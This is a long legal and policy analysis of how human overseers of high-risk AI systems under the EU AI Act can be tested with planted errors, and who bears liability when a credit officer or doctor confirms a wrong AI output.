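The officers are worth having if a wrong refusal is at least 1.27 times as bad as a wrong approval (380 ÷ 300). But if all 380 of their false overrides were refusals of people the system had rightly approved, wrong refusals would rise from 500 to 580, and the officers would not be worth having however the two errors were weighted.

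The bank and its applicants may weigh these mistakes very differently. If the bank earns €600 from a good loan and loses €6,000 on a bad one, the officers in the table increase its monthly losses from €300,000 to €2.4 million. Its finance director would want to remove them, but an applicant who needs a loan to keep her flat would want them to stay. Since Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, the bank cannot decide whether to keep the officers by looking only at its profits. It should not approve everyone either, because lending money to someone who cannot repay it harms that person too. The bank should report the two kinds of mistake separately, and its board should write down how it weighs them.

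### Tests with planted errors

In everyday work, nobody knows which 500 recommendations are wrong. The bank can still test its overseers by planting errors, like those it uses in training, in files whose correct answers it already knows.

If the bank expects a detection rate of around 60% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 93 planted errors (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92.2). An estimate to within 5 points would take 369.

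The 93 errors measure the officers as a group. Measuring each of the eight as precisely would take 744 errors. The calculation also assumes that each planted error provides independent evidence. Showing the same ten errors to eight officers gives 80 answers, but an error that fools one officer will probably fool others, so those answers provide less evidence than 80 different errors would.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. The officers might notice nine in ten misread payslips but only one in ten refusals that penalise parental leave. The bank should therefore estimate the rate separately for each serious kind of error.

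The false override rate is harder to measure with test files. To tell a rate of 4% from the break-even point of 3.2%, the bank would need an estimate to within about half a percentage point, which would take around 5,900 files with correct recommendations. Reviewing real overrides takes less work. In the example with the 4% rate, the officers override 680 recommendations a month (300 rightly and 380 wrongly), which senior lenders could review in 68 hours at six minutes each. The reviewers should not know what the officer decided, and some confirmed recommendations should be mixed in, or the reviewers may assume that every file contains a mistake.

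This method would not work well for estimating the detection rate. The 200 errors the officers missed are among the 9,320 recommendations they confirmed, so a reviewer would have to read about 47 files to find one.

### Making the test realistic and fair

Officers who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than they do at the end of the working week. They will also look harder if one file in five contains an error than if one in 20 does. A separate test with a realistic error rate of 5% would need 1,860 files to include 93 errors, and would take 186 hours.

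Mixing 93 invented applicants into a month's normal work would take about nine hours and barely change the error rate. The forced-error mode that AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, recommends is only for test environments, and the bank should not make its live system produce wrong outputs for real people. Instead, the bank could invent applicants in situations it knows the system misjudges. The officers would see an ordinary file and score, and no real person would receive a wrong refusal.

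Officers cannot phone invented applicants, so the test will miss errors that a call would reveal. It also covers only errors that someone at the bank has thought of. Reusing real mistakes found through appeals would help.

The monitor, who looks for patterns and can stop the system, needs a different test. The bank could add a simulated fault to a copy of her charts, such as 20 wrong recommendations a day to refuse employees of one company, and measure how long she takes to notice. If she takes three days, the same fault in the real system would produce 60 wrong recommendations before she stopped it.

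Secret tests can make staff feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The bank should tell officers in advance that it plants errors in some files, but not which ones. It should also tell them who will see the results and what will happen if they do badly. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, would normally have a say in any technical system that can monitor their performance.

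The bank should also be careful with individual results. If an officer catches 12 out of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The bank has reason to discuss the errors with her but not to cut her bonus. If all eight officers miss the same error, the cause is more likely the screen, the training or the time limit than a lack of effort.

### Why the override rate proves little

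The number of overrides alone doesn't show how well the officers catch errors. The bank may still be tempted to judge them by it, because counting overrides is much easier than planting errors. Suppose the officers override 30 of the month's 10,000 recommendations. That could be excellent work if the system made 40 errors, but if it made 500, they corrected at most 6% of them.

A high override rate is not strong evidence of good oversight either. In the example above, the officers who reduced errors to 295 overrode 395 recommendations, while those who increased them to 580 overrode 680. The bank needs to know which overrides were right and how many errors the officers missed.

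### When there is no agreed correct answer

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. It is fairly easy to tell that a payslip was misread but much harder to judge whether an output is unfair. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that an AI system cannot satisfy them all at once.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. Even if the bank could predict perfectly who would repay, it would have to choose between two definitions of fairness. It could approve everyone who would repay and no one else, with approval rates of 80% and 60%. Or it could approve 700 people in each group, refusing 100 in group A who would have repaid and approving 100 in group B who would not. If an officer overturned 100 refusals in group B to make the rates more equal, those overrides would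 be corrections under the equal-rates definition and errors under the other.

It is also hard to combine different rights into one score. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so good privacy protection could not offset a serious risk of discrimination. The bank does not have to use this method, since *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for the same audience, states that it is not official EU guidance.

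The bank can still test some aspects of fairness without settling the definition. The paired files suggested for choosing overseers, which differ only in the applicant's name or nationality, would also work here. The bank doesn't need to know whether the applicant would repay, because the two decisions should be the same either way. But an officer could pass this test and still treat part-time workers too harshly, which may affect more women than men.

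For other cases, the bank could ask five senior lenders to judge each file and include it in the test only if at least four agree. This would leave out many of the hardest files and so make the officers look better than they are. The bank should report how many files it left out and have the officers discuss those files without being marked on them.

### Who reads the logs

Between tests, the bank can learn from the system's logs. Deployers must generally keep these for at least six months, while financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. Six months would often be too short to check an override, because a borrower may only stop paying after a year or two.

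The logs may not identify the officer. Judging by its contents list, the CEN-CENELEC draft standard on logging would not change this for credit scoring. The bank should therefore make its own record of what the system recommended, when the officer opened the file, which documents she looked at, what she decided and why.

These records help only if someone has the job of reading them. The monitor could check the whole team's records every week, with names removed, for warning signs such as a sudden drop in reading time. Auditors could read a sample of complete cases each quarter. The officer should be able to see her own records, including any decision that the bank later reversed. The head of lending doesn't need access to individual reading times, which he could easily turn into a speed target. Some of these records may later matter in court, which is another reason to decide in advance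 what to keep.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, the bank must update its fundamental rights impact assessment, including the description of human oversight, if the information changes. The bank reports the results to the market surveillance authority on a set template, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page.

The European Commission published a draft of this template on 16 November 2026, invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems, and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their oversight but not to show that it works, so the bank could write that eight trained officers review every recommendation without mentioning that they catch only 10% of the errors. The Commission could make the assessment more useful by adding a question about test results to the template.

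Applicants will usually not see the assessment. Public authorities, but not private banks, must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. The AI Omnibus allows deployers to include in the assessment parts of any data protection impact assessment they have already done under the GDPR. This saves work, but the authority should check that the reused text covers the overseers, who are often not the focus of a data protection assessment.

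### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, a refused applicant could complain to the market surveillance authority that the bank's officers lack the time or competence that Article 26(2) requires. The authority must take her complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on it. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. They can go to court if a data protection authority does not deal with their complaint or inform them of its progress within three months.

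The right authority for a complaint may depend on who built the system. Under the EU's AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose AI model behind them, and it can act on complaints under Article 85. If the software company built its credit system on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the national authority would supervise the bank. An applicant may not know where to complain without knowing whether the officer missed an error because the company's screen was bad or because the bank allowed too little time.

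Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the AI system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. To do this honestly, it should probably say whether the officer relied on anything other than the score. But it does not have to disclose how long she spent on the file or how she performed in tests.

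The bank may also know too little to give a good explanation. Punzi and colleagues describe how companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's general-purpose model often receive only general information about it. This makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system, and the applicant learns less about why she was refused.

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026, but a complaint about the bank's overseers would be premature before 2 December 2027, when the duties in Articles 14 and 26 begin. It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86, since the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk also do not apply until that date.

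**Case C-203/22**, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerns a similar right under the GDPR. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company argues that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

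### Can an applicant challenge the oversight itself?

| Route | What the applicant receives | Use for challenging the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Usually nothing, because the bank sends it to the authority | None |
| Complaint (Article 85) | No right to a decision | Direct but weak: she can allege that the overseers were inadequate |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | Indirect: the explanation may show that the officer added nothing |
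| Explanation under the GDPR (C-203/22) | The procedure and principles behind the automated result | Indirect: she may first have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful |

The judgment behind the last route concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which normally does not apply if a credit officer really considers each case. An applicant who wants the fuller explanation therefore has a reason to argue that the officer only clicked a button. If she succeeds, she may also be able to contest the decision. The AI Act contains the detailed rules on overseers, but the GDPR is the more practical way to challenge token oversight, even though the bank holds nearly all of the evidence.

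None of these routes entitles her to have the officers tested, though an equality body might come closer. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents that the AI Act requires. If these documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, Article 77(3) allows the body to ask the authority to organise technical testing of the AI system. The Act does not specify whether this testing could include the people who oversee the system. It should include them, because testing a credit model without the officers who confirm its refusals would examine only part of the process.

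### Changing the testers

Laux's principle of periodical mandates would limit how long an auditor can review the bank's decisions. It makes sense to limit the test designer's term too. After a few years, officers may recognise her planted errors, for example because she often invents applicants with missing payslips. She may also become reluctant to give bad marks to officers she has befriended.

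But a new tester makes the results harder to compare. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 50% after she takes over, the officers may have got worse, or her errors may be harder to spot. The bank could keep a third of the planted errors similar from one tester to the next and compare the results on those.

EU law generally limits a bank's audit firm to ten years and the firm's main partners on the account to seven. A tester of human oversight should probably have a shorter term, perhaps three years, because officers can learn her habits quickly and her work takes less time to learn than a bank's accounts. She should report to the board and, like any auditor, should not review decisions she helped to make.

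### Publishing the results

Publishing test results would give applicants a better reason to trust the bank than the mere presence of a human overseer, or a reason to go elsewhere if the results were poor. Researchers could also compare ways of organising oversight, which they can rarely do now because companies have little reason to publish failures.

Publishing detection rates could lead banks to make their tests easier. Suppose one bank plants errors that took senior lenders an hour to find and reports a detection rate of 60%. Another leaves the income field blank and reports 95%. The second bank looks better, although it has learned almost nothing from its test. Publication could also make a bank less willing to look for problems.

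A common format would reduce these problems. The bank would publish both rates and their margins of error, the kinds of error it planted, who designed the test, and the pass mark the board set beforehand. It would keep the test files secret and leave out individual officers' results. With only eight officers, it should also avoid breaking the results down by team, since colleagues could easily guess who did badly.

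Until a standards body or authority sets such a format, a reasonable compromise is to give the full results to the market surveillance authority and publish a short summary. The authority could then ask the second bank why its errors were so easy to find.

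## Compensating people harmed when oversight fails

Testing its credit officers may help the bank avoid wrong refusals, but neither the testing nor the AI Act compensates applicants who have already been wrongly refused. An applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, and the bank may have to pay a fine, but she receives none of it. She has to use other laws to recover her losses.

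Someone harmed when a bank officer confirms an AI system's refusal could sue the officer, the bank, the software company, or several of them together. The chances of success depend heavily on the kind of harm. A new EU law makes it easier to sue a software company for a physical injury. Someone who loses money or suffers discrimination must rely mostly on data protection law, equality law and national rules on fault.

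### Claims against the maker of a defective system

The Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for certain damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software is a product under Article 4. The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the text that the Parliament and the Council adopted, include AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computers or in the cloud, and treat an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. A hospital that builds a diagnostic system for its own use is also a manufacturer.

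A system that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lawyers long disputed whether that directive covers software. But if the software company substantially modifies the system in 2027, the modified version counts as a new product and the new rules apply.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong diagnosis is therefore not enough to prove a defect, because a system that misses 5% of tumours may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. A system that misses most tumours on images from a common type of scanner is probably defective.

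Patients rarely know how such a system works, so the directive helps them with the evidence.

| The claimant's difficulty | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The company has the evidence | Orders it to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if it does not |
| She cannot show what went wrong inside the system | Presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the system breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
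| She can prove a defect but not that it caused her injury | Presumes the causal link if such a defect typically causes such damage |
| The technology makes proof excessively difficult | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely |

The company can rebut each presumption with its own evidence. The claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works, since her inability to explain it is why she needs help.

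The disclosure duty applies to the defendant. If the patient sues only the software company, national law determines whether the hospital must hand over its records, such as logs of how long the doctor looked at the image. The patient may therefore have a reason to sue both.

The company also remains responsible for software updates within its control. If its own update makes the system defective, it cannot escape liability by showing that the system was safe when the hospital bought it. This partly answers Laux's 2023 concern that developers increasingly deliver AI as a changing service instead of a finished product, which blurs the line between developing a system and using it.

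### Does the overseer's confirmation break the claim?

Once a patient has proved a defect in a software company's system, Article 13(1) of the directive prevents the company's liability from being reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A doctor who confirms a wrong output is such a third party, so the company has little room to argue that its system only gave advice and that the doctor, who should have known better, made the diagnosis. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce the company's liability.

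The recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company could not defend such a product by pointing to a manual that tells doctors to check every result. The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator losing concentration. Automation bias seems at least as foreseeable, since the AI Act warns providers about it. A product could therefore be defective if the company's case for its safety depends on doctors never getting tired.

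A company has a better argument in the directive's distinction between software and information. In *KRONE* (Case C-65/20, 2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A company could argue that a wrong diagnosis on a screen is also just information that a person chose to follow.

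This argument should probably fail for diagnostic software. The newspaper printed somebody's mistaken advice, whereas the software produces its own results from the patient's scan. The recitals also expressly name AI systems as products. But the Court has not yet ruled on a case in which a human confirmed an AI system's output.

### A doctor confirms a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the doctor confirms the incorrect result. Treatment starts nine months late, costing the patient €100,000 in lost earnings and care. Who has to pay depends on whether the system was defective and whether the doctor was negligent.

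| | The system was defective | The system was not defective |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor was negligent** | The company and the hospital are normally each liable for the full €100,000 | The hospital is liable |
| **The doctor was not negligent** | The company is liable | The patient bears the loss |

The hospital is in the table because national law usually makes it liable for its doctors' mistakes in treating patients. To win against the hospital, the patient would normally have to prove that a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the tumour or ordered another test.

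If the system was defective and the doctor was negligent, a court might consider the company 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. The patient can still claim the whole €100,000 from the company. The company can then try to recover €30,000 from the hospital. If the hospital is bankrupt, the company bears that €30,000 too.

Article 14 of the Product Liability Directive gives the company a right of recourse only against others who are liable under the directive, such as the maker of a defective component. Whether it can recover from the hospital depends on national law. The directive also allows a business customer to waive, by contract, its right to be reimbursed by a small software firm for a defective component. The waiver does not affect the patient, because no contract can limit her claim.

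The hospital's insurer may pay the patient first and then seek the money from the software company. Similarly, under German road traffic law, the vehicle keeper's insurer pays the victim, and the Technical Supervisor is liable only if at fault. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that German insurers often fail to recover the money from manufacturers, because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The new directive could help, because it also covers claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights. An insurer in that position could ask for disclosure and rely on the same presumptions as the patient.

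An injured patient gets no compensation if the system was not defective and the doctor was not negligent. Such cases could become more common as systems improve. If a system is right more often than most doctors, following it will usually look reasonable, and a rare error will not prove a defect. Human oversight does not prevent all such cases, because even a careful overseer will miss some errors.

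### Have the member states adopted the directive?

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but several were far from ready shortly before the deadline. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and eastern Europe, Croatia adopted its law in June, Austria published a draft on 23 October but its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November. If Bulgaria adopts its law late, the new rules would apply retroactively to products marketed after 8 December.

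Germany's government introduced a bill to modernise product liability law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March, and the bill is scheduled to enter into force on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Over the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in implementing the directive in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

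A patient generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so until her country writes it into national law, she may have to rely on the old rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can. If that fails, she may have a claim against the state for transposing the directive late, but she would then face a second dispute about the same injury.

National laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences in the national drafts on disclosure, non-material damage and the "development risk defence", which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive allows states to restrict this defence, so a company that sells the same diagnostic system in two countries could be liable for an undiscoverable defect in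 only one of them.

### The AI Liability Directive and the human in between

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. It would not have made anyone liable without fault.

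For example, a claimant might have shown that a provider had breached Article 14 of the AI Act by designing a system that people could not effectively oversee. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and the output had caused her damage, the court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output, which the provider could then have tried to disprove. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal was not limited to injury, property damage and data loss, so it could have helped someone who suffered discrimination if national law gave her a claim.

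But according to its recitals, the proposed directive did not need to cover damage caused by a person's assessment and action if the AI system had only given that person information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a human, so proving the cause was no harder than in a case without AI. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker pointed out that the directive therefore seemed not to apply where a human action came between the AI's output and the damage.

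This gap would have affected the bank's loan applicants. The presumption could have helped them if the system refused them automatically, but if a credit officer confirmed each refusal, the bank could have argued that the system only gave advice, even if she spent ten seconds on each file. A company could therefore have weakened claims against itself by adding a reviewer who never changed a decision. In Laux's terms, the exception would have affected first-degree oversight, where a person can change the decision before the bank makes it.

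The Commission's reasoning also underestimates how hard it is to prove why a human agreed with a system. A refused applicant doesn't know whether the officer relied on the AI's score, a payslip or personal prejudice. The applicant has to separate the AI's influence from the officer's, which is harder than examining either alone.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A 2024 impact assessment for the European Parliament's research service had recommended turning the proposal into a broader regulation on liability for software. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended that the EU make a single operator strictly liable for harm from high-risk AI. Victims would then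 not have to prove fault. If the rule also covered outputs that people had confirmed, the Commission's exception would no longer matter.

The Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new law, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI too. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

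The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it does not compensate anyone when it fails to. The current debate also focuses on a different problem from the bank's. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute links the renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in which companies' AI agents caused harm during experiments. A law aimed at these incidents could still exclude an ordinary loan refusal that a person confirmed. If the EU revives the directive, it should drop the exception for human advice.

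### A credit officer confirms a discriminatory refusal

Suppose the bank's system marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin because it treats their postcodes as a sign of risk. It recommends refusing a woman a €20,000 loan, and the credit officer confirms the refusal. She borrows the same amount elsewhere for five years at 12% interest instead of 7%, and pays about €2,900 more.

She can't recover this under the Product Liability Directive. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property not used only for professional purposes and loss of data with no professional use. Under the recitals, financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability. She might have a claim if the refusal caused medically recognised depression, but she would still have to show that the credit system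 lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts may be reluctant to treat a credit score as unsafe in that sense.

| Route | What she has to prove | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 82 GDPR | A breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link | The officer's involvement may mean that the ban on automated decisions does not apply |
| Equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination | The bank has the statistics |
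| National fault liability | Usually a breach of duty, fault, damage and a causal link | Some countries rarely compensate purely financial loss |

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and non-material damage. In *Österreichische Post* (Case C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage need not be serious. Once the claimant proves that a breach caused the damage, the Court presumes that the organisation responsible for the data was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

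The bank could not avoid liability just by blaming the officer. In *juris* (Case C-741/21, 2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it, and argued that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The Court held that an organisation does not escape liability by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. This is a strong reason to sue the bank instead of the officer.

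Proving the breach is harder. The applicant can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR only if the officer was not meaningfully involved in the decision. Otherwise, she could argue that the bank processed her data unfairly, but it is less clear whether every discriminatory recommendation breaches the GDPR.

Equality law fits this kind of harm better. EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in services offered to the public, including loans. If the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the bank has to prove that there was none. This applies whether the bias came from the system, the officer or both. If the use of postcodes discriminated only indirectly, the bank could still justify it by showing that it was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. For characteristics such as age or religion, the applicant would depend largely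 on national law, because EU law prohibits those kinds of discrimination mainly at work.

One refused loan seldom gives an applicant enough facts to suggest discrimination. It would help her to know, for example, that the bank approved 70% of comparable applicants from other groups and 50% from hers. In *Meister* (Case C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Applied to lending, this would give the bank some reason to answer her questions. An equality body could also compare many refused loans, which one applicant cannot do.

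Fault liability rules vary between countries. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by fault. German tort law protects interests such as health and property, but compensates purely financial loss only in certain cases, including when the defendant has breached a law meant to protect people like the claimant. A German claim for purely financial loss could therefore depend on whether the AI Act's rules on human oversight count as such a law.

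Under all three routes, she also has to show that the wrong caused her €2,900 loss. If the bank proves that it would have refused her anyway because of large debts, she may receive compensation for the discrimination but not for the extra interest. If she wins, the bank pays first and can try to recover the money from the software company under their contract. If she cannot obtain the evidence, she bears the loss herself.

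### Who should carry the loss?

Liability should give the people who can prevent harm a reason to do so, but responsibility for human oversight is split. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers and deployers each control only some of the causes of automation bias. The overseer controls how carefully she reads a file in the time she is given.

| | Provider | Deployer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
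| Controls the risk through | Training data, screen, instructions and updates | Staffing, training, deadlines and the decision to use the system | Attention to each case |
| Can insure | Usually, but one fault can harm many customers at once | Usually; hospitals have experience with such cover | Only to a limited extent |
| Can pay | Depends on its size | Usually | Rarely |
| Effect on overrides if it alone is liable | The deployer has less reason to correct the system | It has reason to correct the system when doing so reduces harm | She has reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend |

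Making the provider solely liable for wrong outputs would encourage it to build better systems. It could also insure against claims and spread the premiums across its customers. But if one defect causes €100,000 of damage in each of 300 hospitals, the provider owes €30 million at once, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't allow a cap on liability. A small software company might go bankrupt before every patient received compensation.

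Provider liability can also discourage hospitals from correcting errors. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the system's diagnosis is wrong, and any mistake would cause €100,000 in damage. The expected damage is €60,000 if she confirms the diagnosis and €40,000 if she overrides it, so overriding is better for the patient.

If the provider pays for all wrong outputs and the hospital pays for all wrong overrides, the hospital expects to pay nothing for agreeing and €40,000 for overriding. It would save money by telling doctors to agree. Sharing the cost of confirmed errors equally doesn't fix this, because the hospital would still expect to pay only €30,000 for agreeing. Overriding becomes cheaper for the hospital only if it bears more than two thirds (40,000 ÷ 60,000) of the cost of confirmed errors.

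Real hospitals also care about their patients and reputation, and they do not pay for every mistaken override. But the example shows why the recourse rules matter. The Product Liability Directive protects the patient by letting her claim full compensation from the software company. If that company can never recover a share from a careless hospital, the hospital has less reason to give doctors enough time.

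If the deployer pays for both wrong confirmations and wrong overrides, it has a reason to reduce the total damage. But it cannot fix a badly designed screen or retrain the provider's model. Unless it has a workable claim against the provider and access to the evidence, it will pay for errors it could not prevent. A small clinic might also avoid a useful system because it cannot get a large software company to agree to terms that provide these protections.

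Holding only the overseer liable makes little sense. If the bank's system wrongly refuses 20 applicants a day and each loses €2,900, the daily damage is €58,000, more than many employees earn in a year. Making only the officer liable would not give the bank or the software company a reason to fix the cause. It would also give her a reason to agree with the system, because following a tested model is easier to justify than ignoring it.

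When a defect causes physical harm, the provider is a sensible first defendant, since the patient may not know what happened inside the hospital. For loan refusals, the bank should pay first because it chose the system, made the decision and has the records. It should then be able to recover a share from a software company whose design contributed to the refusal. Each organisation would then be responsible for the part it controls, and the applicant would not have to work out how to divide liability between them.

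Even then, liability might change the bank's behaviour only slightly. If one in 20 wrongly refused applicants recovered €2,900, a wrong refusal would cost the bank an average of €145, compared with €6,000 for a bad loan in the earlier example. Collective claims would give the bank a stronger incentive to change, because it could no longer rely on most applicants doing nothing.

Insurance could make these claims easier to pay. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. But insurance can give banks less reason to be careful if they all pay the same premium. An insurer could instead ask for the detection rates from each bank's tests and charge more if its officers missed most of the planted errors.

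### Should a breach of Article 14 or 26 prove fault?

The AI Act doesn't settle whether people can claim compensation for a company's breach of these articles. The Court of Justice could decide that the articles protect individuals as well as the public. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (Case C-100/21, 2023), it held that EU approval rules for cars also protect the buyer of a car with an illegal device that weakens its emissions controls, so national law must provide for compensation. The argument for the AI Act is at least as strong, because Article 14 expressly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. German lawyers make a similar argument about driverless vehicles, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that a keeper who breaches statutory duties could be liable because those duties protect other people.

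Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured patient could rely on a breach of Article 14 without having to prove fault. If the software company's screen made effective oversight impossible, she could argue that the system breached a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should therefore presume it was defective. A breach of Article 26 would not normally show that the software was defective, because that article concerns the hospital's organisation. She cannot use the Article 14 argument yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, but existing rules on medical devices could support the same presumption.

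For fault claims, a court could treat a breach as one piece of evidence, as raising a presumption that the company can rebut, or as conclusive proof. Conclusive proof would be too harsh because Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence without defining it, so a bank might learn only in court that its two-day course was too short. The breach may also have nothing to do with the harm. If an untrained officer refuses credit to someone whose employer sent a false payslip, better training on the credit model would probably not have changed the decision.

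Treating the breach only as evidence would often help the applicant too little. She would have to show how the officer reached the decision, and automation bias is very hard to prove in a single case. The bank can explain its training, workload and checks more easily than the applicant can discover them.

A rebuttable presumption would be fairer. If the applicant shows that the bank gave staff only two minutes for every six minutes of work, the court would presume both that the bank was at fault and that adequate oversight would have caught the error. The bank could rebut this by showing, for example, that the officer spent 20 minutes on this file and called the applicant. The second presumption should apply only to errors that the missing safeguard was meant to catch. A breach of Article 14 should count against the provider and a breach of Article 26 against the deployer, so that the bank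 is not automatically liable for a badly designed interface, or the software company for the bank's understaffing.

Formal compliance should not prove that a company was not at fault. A bank could pass a checklist audit even though its own tests showed that the officers overseeing its AI missed 90% of wrong refusals. If formal compliance protected the bank from claims, it would have less reason to act on those results. A court should be able to ask what the bank knew about its overseers' performance and what it did in response.

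## The overseer's own liability and blame

If a court orders the bank to compensate a wrongly refused applicant, the credit officer who confirmed the refusal usually runs little risk of having to pay part of the compensation. An overseer in a hospital or a test car faces more legal risk, because one missed error there can kill someone and lead to a prosecution.

### Fines fall on the company

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties under Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €30 million would pay at most €900,000.

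These fines are for "operators", and an employed overseer is not an operator. She could receive one only if she were also the deployer, like the self-employed mortgage broker who oversees her own system. A breach of Article 26(2) also means that the bank chose or equipped her badly, so fining her for it would make little sense. The authority must consider the operator's technical and organisational measures when it sets the amount, so a bank that ignored its own test results should expect a larger fine.

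The Act does not shield her from other laws, however. National rules on civil liability, employment and crime decide what she risks personally.

### What an employee owes

An applicant could in principle sue the credit officer herself. In Germany the applicant would rarely win, because tort law there seldom compensates purely financial loss. France's highest civil court held in *Costedoat* (2000) that employees who act within the limits of their job are generally not liable to third parties. The bank is also the better defendant, because most European countries hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. German tort law lets an employer escape liability if it proves that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, but this defence does not apply to duties the bank owes its customers under a contract or while negotiating one.

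The more realistic risk is that the bank pays the applicant and then tries to recover the money from the officer. German labour courts use a sliding scale to limit how much the bank can recover.

| The officer's fault | What she owes the bank | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing | She misreads one figure in a long file |
| Ordinary negligence | A share of the loss | She skips a document that she had time to read |
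| Gross negligence | Usually all of it, but a court can set a limit | She watches a film while confirming refusals |
| Intent | All of it | She refuses applicants because of their origin |

The overseer's share of the loss depends on the risks of the work, her pay and position, and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. The employer's own mistakes count too, so a bank that gave her 101 seconds per application would recover less, or nothing. The employer also has to prove that she was at fault.

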